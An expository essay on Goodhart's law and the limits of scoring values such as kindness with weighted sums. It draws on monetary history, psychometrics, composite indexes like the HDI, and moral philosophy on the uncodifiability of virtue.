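# Goodhart's law and the problem of scoring human values with weighted indicators

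## What does Goodhart's law say, and what would a kindness score look like?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, and it began as a joke about the money supply. Writers have since applied it to school examinations, university audits and, more recently, the training of AI systems.

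The law matters whenever people care about something they can't measure directly, such as kindness. A school or employer that wants to reward kindness, or an engineer who wants a chatbot to show it, has to judge by signs like what people say, what they do for one another, and how often they refuse. The obvious method is to give each sign positive or negative points and add them up. This raises the questions of whether the total can stand for kindness and what happens to it when someone tries to raise it. Economists met similar questions early, in a case involving quarterly figures.

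### The British money supply, 1970 to 1973

At the end of the 1960s the Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out whether the amount of money people held followed a predictable rule. Economists call such a rule a demand-for-money function. In the form that the Bank's economists used, it looks roughly like this:

log(desired money) = a₀ + a₁ × log(real income) + a₂ × log(price level) + a₃ × log(interest rate)

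People want to hold more money when incomes and prices rise, and less when other assets pay more interest, so a₃ is negative. The equation is a weighted sum whose weights the economists estimated from past data. Goodhart and Crockett (1970) reported the Bank's results in *The importance of money*, where the relation looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits.

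The main British banks had been under direct limits on lending more or less continuously since 1939, and the Bank thought the limits were inefficient and increasingly easy to get round. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the stable equation gave the Bank one argument for dropping them: if money holdings responded to interest rates in a known way, the authorities could steer the money supply by moving interest rates alone. The Treasury worried about an explosion of credit but relented. In 1971 the authorities abandoned the ceilings on lending, and the big banks gave up their agreements on what interest to pay. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience of running the new system troublesome and at times unhappy.

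Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche, an economist at the Bank, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten, and eight of those errors were more than twice the equation's standard error, its normal margin. For companies' M3 holdings, the error exceeded 11 per cent in the third quarter of 1973. The M1 equation did much better, with only two errors more than twice its standard error.

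Hacche argues, and Goodhart agrees, that the reform changed the behaviour behind the old pattern. Once free to compete, banks bid for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for money placed with a bank at interest), which made broad money more profitable to hold. Competition grew so fierce that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a bank loan and putting it straight back on deposit. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation, the growth of M3 became easier to explain, but he warned against relying on the new version in future. Other economists blamed monetary policy that was too loose. By the end of 1973 the authorities had returned to direct controls, limiting the growth of interest-bearing deposits.

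Banks wanted market share and borrowers wanted cheap funds, and nobody was trying to raise M3 for its own sake. The Bank used an equation that summarised how people behaved under one set of rules to justify a different set.

Demand-for-money equations became less reliable in most rich economies between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdown was almost always in the equation for the monetary aggregate the central bank had chosen to guide policy. In a first-person entry that the blog Central Bank Online reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he adds that each country had picked the aggregate whose record looked most stable. Luck could explain only part of the breakdown. The best record among several usually owes something to chance, but losing that advantage would only make the chosen aggregate as unstable as the others, not more so.

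### Three versions of the law

Goodhart stated the law in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He later called this a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. His versions of the law vary in strength. In his 1997 memoir, he left out "tend to" and said that the regularity collapses. In a milder version, which Steele (1999) quotes in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, he said only that when policy changes, there is "no guarantee" that past relations will continue exactly.

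Steele gives the example of wedding ring sales, which might well predict births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples could still marry without rings and have children without marrying. Steele compares the law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relations estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another. Lucas's argument allows for prediction if economists model how people will react to the new policy. Goodhart stated his law without such an exception, and Steele suspects that he overstated it for effect.

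The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposes that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it is meant to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference, and earlier formulations go back to 1969.

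Campbell claims that the more depends on an indicator, the more likely it is to be distorted. He compares voting figures in Chicago with census figures. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because jobs and money had long depended on the vote and almost nothing had depended on the census. Unlike Goodhart, he also claims that the activity being measured suffers. He says achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers teach normally for general competence, but when scores become the goal, the tests lose that value and the teaching gets worse. He calls his evidence, which ranges from police records to Soviet nail factories, "predominantly anecdotal", and he offers the law at least for the United States. He also names indicators that seemed to resist distortion, including the cost-of-living index.

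The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote the sentence most people know as Goodhart's law. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’*, her paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin had written something similar the year before, and the press had been sharpening the idea even earlier. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) attributed to Goodhart the idea that a statistic that is accurate when used for observation will "at once" become inaccurate when used for control. It added that M3, a measure of the money supply, would doubtless become reliable now that nobody would heed its target.

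Of the three, Strathern makes the most sweeping claim about the measure itself. Her wording has no "tend to" or "the more", so a single measure that stayed good after becoming a target would refute it, taken literally, but would not refute Campbell's law or the cautious form of Goodhart's. Only Campbell, however, says that the activity itself deteriorates. A measure can become less informative while the thing people care about improves, as when pupils learn more but their scores rise faster still. Someone who cites "Goodhart's law" to show that a target did damage therefore needs Campbell's claim and evidence for it in the case at hand.

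### A score for kindness

The *target value* is what somebody cares about and wants more of, such as low inflation in the central banks' case or kindness in this one. An *indicator* is something observable that people take as a sign of the target value, such as the number of kind words a person says in a week. A *proxy* is any measure that someone uses in place of the target value, whether one indicator or many combined.

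The usual way to combine indicators is to multiply each by a number, its *weight*, and add the results. A positive weight rewards the indicator and a negative weight penalises it. The total is a *weighted sum*:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is an indicator and each w its weight. If the weights add up to one, people call the result a weighted average. *Optimization pressure* is how hard people or machines select or act to raise a score. A researcher who computes scores and files them away applies next to none. An employer who promotes the top scorer applies a good deal more, and a program that tries a million variations and keeps the best applies more again.

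Combining several signs looks like progress over relying on one. Campbell himself assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he notes that V. F. Ridgway, who wrote on performance measures in 1956, doubted it. So suppose that someone scores kindness each week with four indicators:

score = 2 × kind words + 3 × favours − 4 × harsh words − 1 × refusals

The formula has some basis, since kind people tend to say kind things and do favours, and cruel people say harsh things more often. But suppose Ana flatters everyone she meets. In one week she says ten kind words and does one favour, and she never speaks harshly or refuses a request. In the same week, Ben says two kind words and does three favours. He also tells a friend one hard truth, that the friend's gambling is out of control, and twice refuses to lend him money for it.

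| Indicator | Weight | Ana's count | Ana's points | Ben's count | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind words | +2 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Favours | +3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Harsh words | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Refusals | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **Score** | | | **23** | | **7** |

By this formula Ana is much the kinder of the two. Most people who knew the facts would say the opposite.

The weights are part of the problem. A favour earns only one and a half times as much as a compliment, though a favour may take an afternoon and a compliment a second. If a favour earned 12 points, with everything else unchanged, Ben would lead by 34 to 32. Setting the weight on kind words to zero, to stop rewarding flattery, would leave Ben and Ana tied at 3, because the penalties for his honesty and his refusals cancel most of what his favours earn. The signs of the weights are in doubt as well as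 their sizes, since Ben loses points for what was arguably the kindest thing he did all week.

Changing the weights cannot make up for what the four counts leave out. Refusing to pay for a friend's gambling and refusing to drive a sick neighbour to hospital each count as one refusal, so they affect the score equally whatever the weight on refusals is. The counts also omit whether the harsh word was true, whether Ana meant her compliments, and what the friend needed that week. Fixing this would require new observations, and some of these facts are hard for any observer to get.

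Both faults would exist even if Ana and Ben had never heard of the score. A different fault appears when they know about it and something depends on the result. A better formula might closely match the judgement of people's friends in every week before anyone published it. During those weeks, people would have said kind words for the ordinary reasons. A prize for high scores would give them a new reason, so even if the formula had no errors beforehand, the link between kind words and kindness may break down, as the link between M3 and incomes did.

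Under the four-part score, Ana could add 20 points with ten more compliments, which would take a few minutes. Ben could most easily raise his score by keeping quiet about the gambling, which adds 4 points, and lending the money both times, which adds another 2. That would take him from 7 to 13. If the observer also counted the two loans as favours, Ben would reach 19, nearly triple his original score, even though the loans would give his friend more money to lose.

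## When does a weighted sum represent a value correctly?

The kindness score counts a favour as one and a half kind words, whoever does it and whatever else happens that week. Every weighted sum has fixed *trade-off rates* like this. The trade-off rate between two indicators is how much of one makes up for losing one unit of the other, and in a weighted sum it is the ratio of their weights. A weighted sum represents a value correctly only if those rates are right for that value. Often they aren't, but weighted sums still have an impressive record as predictors, because a formula can predict well without meeting this condition.

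### What adding assumes

A constant trade-off rate means that the hundredth kind word of the week adds as much to the score as the first. It also allows full compensation, which means that enough of one indicator makes up for having none of another. A man who never does anyone a favour can match a neighbour who does ten by saying fifteen more kind words, and someone who says twenty harsh things can cancel them with forty compliments.

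Adding also assumes independence, meaning that the worth of one indicator does not depend on the level of the rest. The economist Gérard Debreu worked out in 1960 what this requires, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave the theory its standard treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Take any group of indicators and compare two weeks that differ only in that group. Whichever week is better must stay better if the remaining indicators, which the two weeks share, move to some other level. If a and b are two settings of the group, and c and d are two settings of the rest, then:

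(a, c) is at least as good as (b, c) exactly when (a, d) is at least as good as (b, d)

Suppose this holds for every group, at least three indicators matter, and the ranking of weeks is complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps. Then some score of the form v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ) reproduces the ranking. Each v is a function of one indicator and can curve, for example so that later kind words count for less than earlier ones. A weighted sum is the special case in which every v is a straight line.

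Keeney and Raiffa, who applied the theory to practical decisions in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), call this condition mutual preferential independence. For choices that involve risk, they require a stronger condition, additive independence. For a sick neighbour who wants both meals and company, this means that a coin toss between getting both and getting neither must be exactly as good as a coin toss between getting only meals and only company. Many people would prefer the second toss, which guarantees one of the two.

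The kindness score fails even the weaker condition. Suppose Ben has time either to say three kind words to a friend or to do the friend three small favours. In an ordinary week, most people would probably think the favours kinder. But suppose he lost his temper on Monday and said three harsh things to the same friend. Three kind words, if they amount to an apology, may now do more good than three favours done in silence. The score puts the favours ahead both times, by 9 points to 6 in the ordinary week and by −3 to −6 after the quarrel. No choice of weights can make the ranking change, because the harsh words subtract the same amount from both options. Replacing the weights with curved functions doesn't help, for the same reason.

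Adding a separate indicator for apologies, or a term that multiplies the indicators for kind and harsh words, would fix this case. But every other interaction between indicators needs its own fix, and someone has to notice the interaction first.

### Adding people is different from adding signs

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three conditions hold. First, every member ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average utility of a prospect's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Second, rankings made on behalf of society follow the same rule. Third, society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is.

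Harsanyi adds up people, not observable signs. The notation that Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, uses for social welfare makes the difference plain:

W(U₁(x₁), …, Uₙ(xₙ))

Here x₁ describes the first person's situation, U₁ turns that description into a single number, and W combines the numbers for everyone. Harsanyi's theorem is about W. It allows U to take any shape, including one in which company is worth little to someone who has nothing to eat. The theorem therefore doesn't support a score that adds kind words to favours, because that score combines things within one person's situation or conduct. Adding across people also requires some way to compare different people's well-being. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, treats that problem as separate from the question of when proxies fail.

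### The record of simple sums

The best argument for weighted sums comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' and counsellors' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Pollock quotes Meehl's tally in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*: 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the human judges or better. Most of the studies involved predicting success in training, relapse into crime or recovery from psychosis.

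One of the formulas was a simple count. Burgess took 1,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, favoured success or failure. Predictions of failure based on the count were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the count, but they could leave out doubtful cases, whereas the formula had to classify every case.

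In 1954, Meehl thought the evidence did not yet support a sweeping generalisation about whether formal methods predict better than clinicians. By 1996 he could cite 136 studies, no more than 5 per cent of which favoured the clinician. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formal methods had an average advantage of about 10 per cent, and a substantial advantage in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis. Their comparison covers any fixed statistical procedure, not only weighted sums.

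The psychologist Robyn Dawes asked whether such formulas needed good weights. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports results he had collected with Bernard Corrigan. The table shows correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the sign of each weight and drew its size at random, 10,000 times per study. The fitted weights come from a regression, which finds the weights that best match past data, and the table gives their performance on new cases.

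| What was predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades of the same 90, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
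| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. They also beat fitted weights for grades and faculty ratings, but fitted weights did clearly better for psychiatric diagnosis. Sample size probably explains some of this, because a regression with few data fits its weights partly to noise. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 observations per indicator before they do better than equal ones. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, about 78 patients per score, while the Illinois study had nine students per indicator.

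The choice of weights can matter surprisingly little. If two indicators, X and Y, are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80, even though the first gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the reverse. If X and Y correlate at .5, the two scores correlate at about .93. If X and Y correlate at −.5, the scores correlate at only .50, and the choice of weights matters a great deal.

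Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much accuracy a score loses when it ignores the true weights. He assumed uncorrelated indicators on a common scale, with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave every indicator a weight of 0.5. The average squared error is then 1/48 per indicator, so a score with three indicators loses about 6 per cent of the outcome's variance. (Wainer prints 1/96, because his integral leaves out a factor of two, but the loss is modest either way.) He advises researchers to orient every indicator so that higher values predict a higher outcome, put them all on a common scale and add them up, dropping any indicator whose direction they don't know.

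The ellipses in the last row of the table show that a weighted sum can predict values well without representing them exactly. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for its size, eccentricity and greyness. This formula violates independence, because an ellipse with i = 1 and j = 8 is worth less than one with i = 3 and j = 4 when k is 1 (17 against 19), but more when k is 3 (35 against 33). No weighted sum can represent these values exactly, but an equally weighted sum still correlated with them at .97. For good predictions, Dawes requires only that a higher reading on each indicator go with a higher outcome, whatever the other readings are. The ellipses meet this condition, but refusals don't, because some of them, like Ben's to his gambling friend, are kind.

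Almost all of this evidence also concerns outcomes that somebody could eventually check, like grades or a diagnosis. Dawes thinks a sum is still worth using without such a check, provided people know which indicators matter and in which direction. His example is a student's long-term professional fulfilment. The sum may be better than unaided judgement, but nobody can calculate how good it is. The same would be true of a kindness score unless someone accepted another measure, such as the verdict of friends, as the standard.

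Finally, the researchers tested their formulas on people who had not been admitted, paroled or diagnosed using them. Students had always had reasons to raise their grades and test scores, and these still had some predictive value, so indicators can evidently remain useful under some pressure. Dawes answers many technical, psychological and ethical objections to deciding by formula, but he doesn't discuss what applicants would do once they knew the formula.

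Dawes's simplest formula predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Of 30 happily married couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. In one later study the difference correlated with happiness at .40, and in another at .81. Dawes suspects that the second figure is so high because the couples rated their marriages after doing the counting, which could have affected their ratings. One participant decided to divorce when she saw her totals. Harford (2026) retells the story in *The surprising power of simple predictions* and advises asking about the relationship before counting. None of these couples was trying to improve the figure, so the studies don't show whether the formula would still predict happiness if they were.

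### Stated weights and actual influence

Wainer and Dawes both put indicators on a common scale before adding them. The usual method, standardising, is to subtract the average from each reading and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings spread. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add raw admission test scores, which run from 500 to 800 for serious applicants, to grade averages, which run from 3.0 to 4.0. The grades would have almost no effect on who came first.

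The kindness score has the same fault. Suppose that the number of kind words people say in a week has a standard deviation of 20, the number of favours they do has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. If each kind word earns 2 points and each favour earns 3, kind words account for about 98 per cent of the variation in the points from these two indicators. The score therefore ranks people almost entirely by how talkative they are, even though a favour has the larger weight.

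Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate the problem with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, then publications account for seven ninths of the variation in the dean's index and the others for one ninth each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, which must be a slip, since the three shares have to add up to one.)

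Standardising fixes this, but correlations between the indicators can still make them count unequally. Suppose all three indicators vary equally, and teaching and administration correlate with each other at .7, while publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation between the equally weighted index and publications is .227, but for each of the other two it is .657. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the index is meant to treat them equally.

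The Denver police's choice of a new bullet in the 1970s involved this kind of double counting, perhaps without harm. According to Dawes, the policymakers could not agree on how to weight stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, and the psychologists Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. But the two risks rose and fell together almost perfectly, so equal weights gave harm roughly twice the weight of stopping power. The bullet selected with this score had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

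People easily confuse two meanings of "weight". A lecturer deciding how to spend a free afternoon should look at the stated weights, since an extra unit of any indicator adds exactly its weight to her score. If she wants the most points per hour, she may work only on the indicator that adds points fastest. A dean ranking the lecturers needs to know each indicator's influence, which depends on how much the lecturers differ on it and how it correlates with the other indicators. Paruolo and colleagues measured influence by how much the variation in an index would shrink, on average, if one indicator stayed fixed. They applied this to six published indexes, including two university league tables, and in many cases an indicator's stated importance was far from its influence. Often, because the indicators were correlated, no set of nonnegative weights adding up to one could have produced the stated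 importance.

### The Human Development Index

One of the six was the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It ranks countries by life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Statisticians convert each to a scale from 0 to 1, after taking the logarithm of income so that an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. Call the three results L, S and Y. Until 2010 the index was their ordinary average, and since then it has been their geometric mean:

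old HDI = (L + S + Y) / 3

new HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

A country with 0.6 on all three scales gets 0.6 under both formulas. A country with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 also got 0.6 under the old one, but gets only about 0.5 under the new one. If any component is zero, the new index is zero, however high the others are. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defends the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argues that under the old formula, a country that had just suffered an epidemic had no more reason to put health first than before.

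The geometric mean does not allow full compensation or constant trade-off rates between the three scales, but it still satisfies independence as Debreu defined it. When all three components are above zero, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ranking of two countries never depends on a component that has the same value for both.

The economist Martin Ravallion worked out what the new formula implies about the worth of a year of life. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculates how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. Under the old formula, the answer for small changes was:

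income per person × (range of the log-income scale) / (range of the life-expectancy scale)

If the ranges stay the same, the geometric mean multiplies this price by Y/L. A small gain in a component raises a product more when that component is low, so in a country where Y is close to zero, income becomes very valuable and a year of life is worth correspondingly less income. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

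The index's implied value for a year of life was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, which was less than 0.3 per cent of average annual income there. It was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed only by a factor of 460. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents per person a year and shortened lives by a year would have increased the country's score.

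Rodríguez objects to reading these figures as the value of longevity. He says the HDI measures people's capabilities, the conditions they have for leading lives they value. Income adds a lot to these when people lack food and shelter and very little when they are rich, so the ratio looks enormous. Fleurbaey offers a different defence, that an extra year of life is better with Italian income and schooling than with Zimbabwean, so it should add more to Italy's index. This doesn't mean that saving lives in Italy matters more, because a fair assessment of the whole world would give priority to worse-off countries.

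Fleurbaey answers the complaint that the index values lives unequally between countries, but his argument relies on priority between countries, so it doesn't apply to Ravallion's 52-cent policy, which involves only one country. Whether the price in that policy is absurd depends on where the income scale starts. If income at the floor is so low that nothing else matters, almost any sacrifice for a little more income makes sense. Fleurbaey accepts that the choice of zero needs either strong arguments or a check that the results don't depend on it.

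In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion agrees that the old formula's perfect substitution was dubious. He would replace it with an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, which also relaxes perfect substitution but has trade-offs Ravallion finds less objectionable. In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Eduardo Zambrano finds that Chakravarty's indexes have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

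Rankings and averages can also hide a large change in trade-offs. Rodríguez calculated that the average HDI of sub-Saharan Africa was 62.3 per cent of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one. Someone who read only the league table would hardly have noticed the difference. But the same change could let a government trying to raise its score offset the loss of a year of its citizens' life expectancy with a much smaller gain elsewhere in the index.

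## What do observable signs of kindness miss?

Anyone who builds a score for kindness has to decide beforehand which acts to count. The philosopher John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can write down in advance what a kind person knows about how to act. He is arguing against moral codes and doesn't discuss scores, but both require a description that picks out the kind acts before they happen.

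### What a kind person notices

McDowell starts from the fact that a kind person behaves kindly whenever the situation calls for it. A lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct, but a kind person acts because the situation calls for it, so she must be aware that it does. McDowell treats this reliable sensitivity as a form of knowledge and compares it to perception. A kind person can have this knowledge without the word "kindness", as long as she sees something as the thing to do.

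On this account, an act doesn't show kindness if the person needed some further incentive to do it, such as a good reputation. A favour earns 3 points on the kindness score whether someone does it because a neighbour is ill or to win a prize. A kind person who would have helped anyway doesn't become less kind when someone offers a prize, but an observer who sees only the favour can no longer tell her from someone who helped to win it.

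McDowell also argues that kindness takes more than being gentle with people's feelings. Suppose a man will be upset if his sister receives her rightful share of an inheritance. Sparing his feelings would be wrong, and McDowell holds that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct. A kind person must therefore recognise when a right matters more than a feeling, which takes a sense of fairness. By the same reasoning, a kind person needs every other virtue too, so a complete kindness score would need indicators for all of them. Many people would reject the claim that kindness requires the other virtues, since they know someone who is kind but not very fair. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this claim.

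McDowell thinks there is no general principle that a kind person could combine with the facts to work out what to do. However subtle the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to the person who wrote them and hasn't changed her mind. He follows Aristotle in thinking that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

McDowell offers little direct proof that kindness can't be codified. He mostly argues against one reason for doubting it, the assumption that people can judge consistently only if they follow a rule that someone could state. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to add 2 each time writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the rule his teacher meant and some other rule, and his saying "I'm adding 2 each time"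 wouldn't have settled which one he was following. McDowell concludes that people agree, even in arithmetic, because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If so, judgements of kindness can be consistent and correct without a formula behind them. This answers the objection that there has to be a code, but doesn't show that there isn't one.

McDowell thinks a kind person is guided by which fact stands out to her. Suppose she misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Concern for friends explains why she might do this, but other concerns could have applied that evening, and she had to see that this was the one to act on. Once she sees this, the attractions of the party no longer count as a reason to go. McDowell says they are silenced rather than outweighed. A weighted sum cannot silence an indicator in this way, because any indicator with a nonzero weight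 changes the total whenever it is present. McDowell does allow comparisons of size at an earlier stage, since whether courage requires someone to face a danger depends partly on how grave it is compared with what is at stake. But he thinks nobody can rank such concerns in advance for every situation.

### Describing and judging with one word

Kindness is an example of what Bernard Williams called a thick concept in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act kind, cruel or generous both describes and judges it, while calling it good gives almost no information about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that Williams thought the world guides how people apply such concepts and the concepts guide what people do.

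If the descriptive and evaluative parts of "kind" could be separated, a scorer could keep the description and leave out the judgement. For example, if "kind" meant "gives up time or comfort to meet another person's need, and is good for that reason", an observer could count acts that fit the first half. McDowell argued against this separation in a 1981 paper. He imagined an outsider who doesn't share the concerns behind a community's word for a virtue. If a neutral description fixed what the word applied to, she could learn that description and apply the word correctly to new cases without seeing its point, which McDowell found hard to believe.

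Many philosophers hold that kind acts share no pattern that someone could pick out without the concept of kindness, a claim they call shapelessness. Margaret Little's example is cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing pain during a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin's example is a child who badly wants chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, or it may be kind if it protects her teeth, but if someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder.

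Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes both examples but doubts that they reveal anything special about values. He finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest explicit claim he has seen is that, for all anyone knows, it may be true. "Painful", "horse" and "red" are also hard to define without using the word itself or a close relative. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects even though there is no reason in physics to group them together.

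Farmers can still count horses accurately because they know a horse when they see one. Similarly, someone who understands kindness can count kind acts. The argument from shapelessness therefore applies to indicators that an observer could use without understanding kindness, such as the number of times a person says "thank you". A count of acts that the person's friends found kind avoids this objection, but it relies on the friends to make the judgement that the formula was supposed to replace.

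### The argument that there must be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to the shapelessness view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how much facts affect moral judgement. People who learn that someone broke a promise may think the act wrong. They change their minds on hearing that breaking it saved a life, and change back on hearing that many more people died as a result.

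Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument is about how people learn words. People meet only finitely many examples of any word, yet they apply it to cases they have never seen. They think the best explanation is that the cases share something that learners have learned to recognize. What the cases share may be enormously complex, and it may be a list of features, at least one of which is present in every case. They also argue that words apply because of how things are. If right acts had nothing in common at the factual level, it would be incredible that people applied the same word to them so consistently.

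Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several replies. Jay Garfield objects that a pattern has to be short and clear for people to learn it, and nobody has produced one, even for a word like "game". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin, which suggests that they learn what typical cases are like rather than what all cases share. John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people learn defaults with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and withdraw the conclusion when they hear that the bird is a penguin. Tsu adds, in the spirit of McDowell, that the way people respond to the cases may be what unites them. In China, an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents may be showing filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in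 common and still not understand why people call them pious.

Garfield's objection is weaker than it looks, because people often learn patterns that they can't state. Most native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to give the rule. Rosch's and Horty's accounts also describe patterns, though looser ones than a feature shared by every case. Even McDowell accepts that some physiological mechanism may underlie what people do. So something finite probably does sort the cases, if we count the responses of the person judging as part of it.

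None of this supports a short formula. Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim only that a pattern exists, and they put no limit on its length. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts matter to whether an act is kind. They can combine in about 1.07 billion ways, and a complete table would need a verdict for each. A weighted sum of the same facts has 30 weights. It matches the table only if the verdicts have the simple structure that adding requires, and the examples of the quarrel and the apology showed that verdicts about kindness don't.

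If two acts that are alike in every factual respect can't differ in kindness, a very long formula could score kindness correctly by listing every possible act with the right verdict. Particularists, who deny that morality rests on principles, generally accept that such lists exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Neither they nor their opponents call the lists principles, because the lists contain masses of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

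Even a scorer who doesn't care about explanation would need a way to fill in the table and observe the facts it requires. A row for insincere compliments doesn't help someone who can't tell which compliments are insincere. Wittgenstein's pupil illustrates a further difficulty, which is that any finite set of correct verdicts fits many tables, including some that give the wrong verdict in the next case. Whether a machine can still learn the right pattern from examples is partly an empirical question.

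Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend a position between the short formula and the endless list. They are generalists, who think morality rests on principles. In *Principled Ethics* (2006) they argue that a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and a finite number of conditions can switch those reasons on or off in regular ways. Critics reply that this assumes wisdom is more reliable than it is. Uri Leibowitz, for example, sees it as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances.

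Selim Berker objects to particularism on different grounds. He argues that if no finitely stated function turns the reasons in a case into a verdict, it becomes unclear what it means to say that a reason counts in favour of an act. That is a good argument for some method of combining reasons, but the method need not be addition. McKeever and Ridge's own account includes conditions that cancel a reason altogether, and particularists such as Jonathan Dancy had already described reasons that change direction with context. So a scorer who accepted everything the generalists say would still have no grounds for giving each indicator one fixed weight.

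### Measuring a trait that nobody can observe

Psychologists want to measure traits such as kindness and anxiety but can't observe them directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to check measures of such traits. They defined a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that a test is assumed to reflect. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of that attribute.

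A kindness test can't be checked against a single outcome, as a test of academic ability can be checked against students' grades. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl propose deriving many predictions from a theory of the quality being measured and seeing how many hold. For example, a theory of kindness might predict that high scorers help when nobody is watching and have friends who describe them as kind. If a prediction fails, the test or the theory may be at fault.

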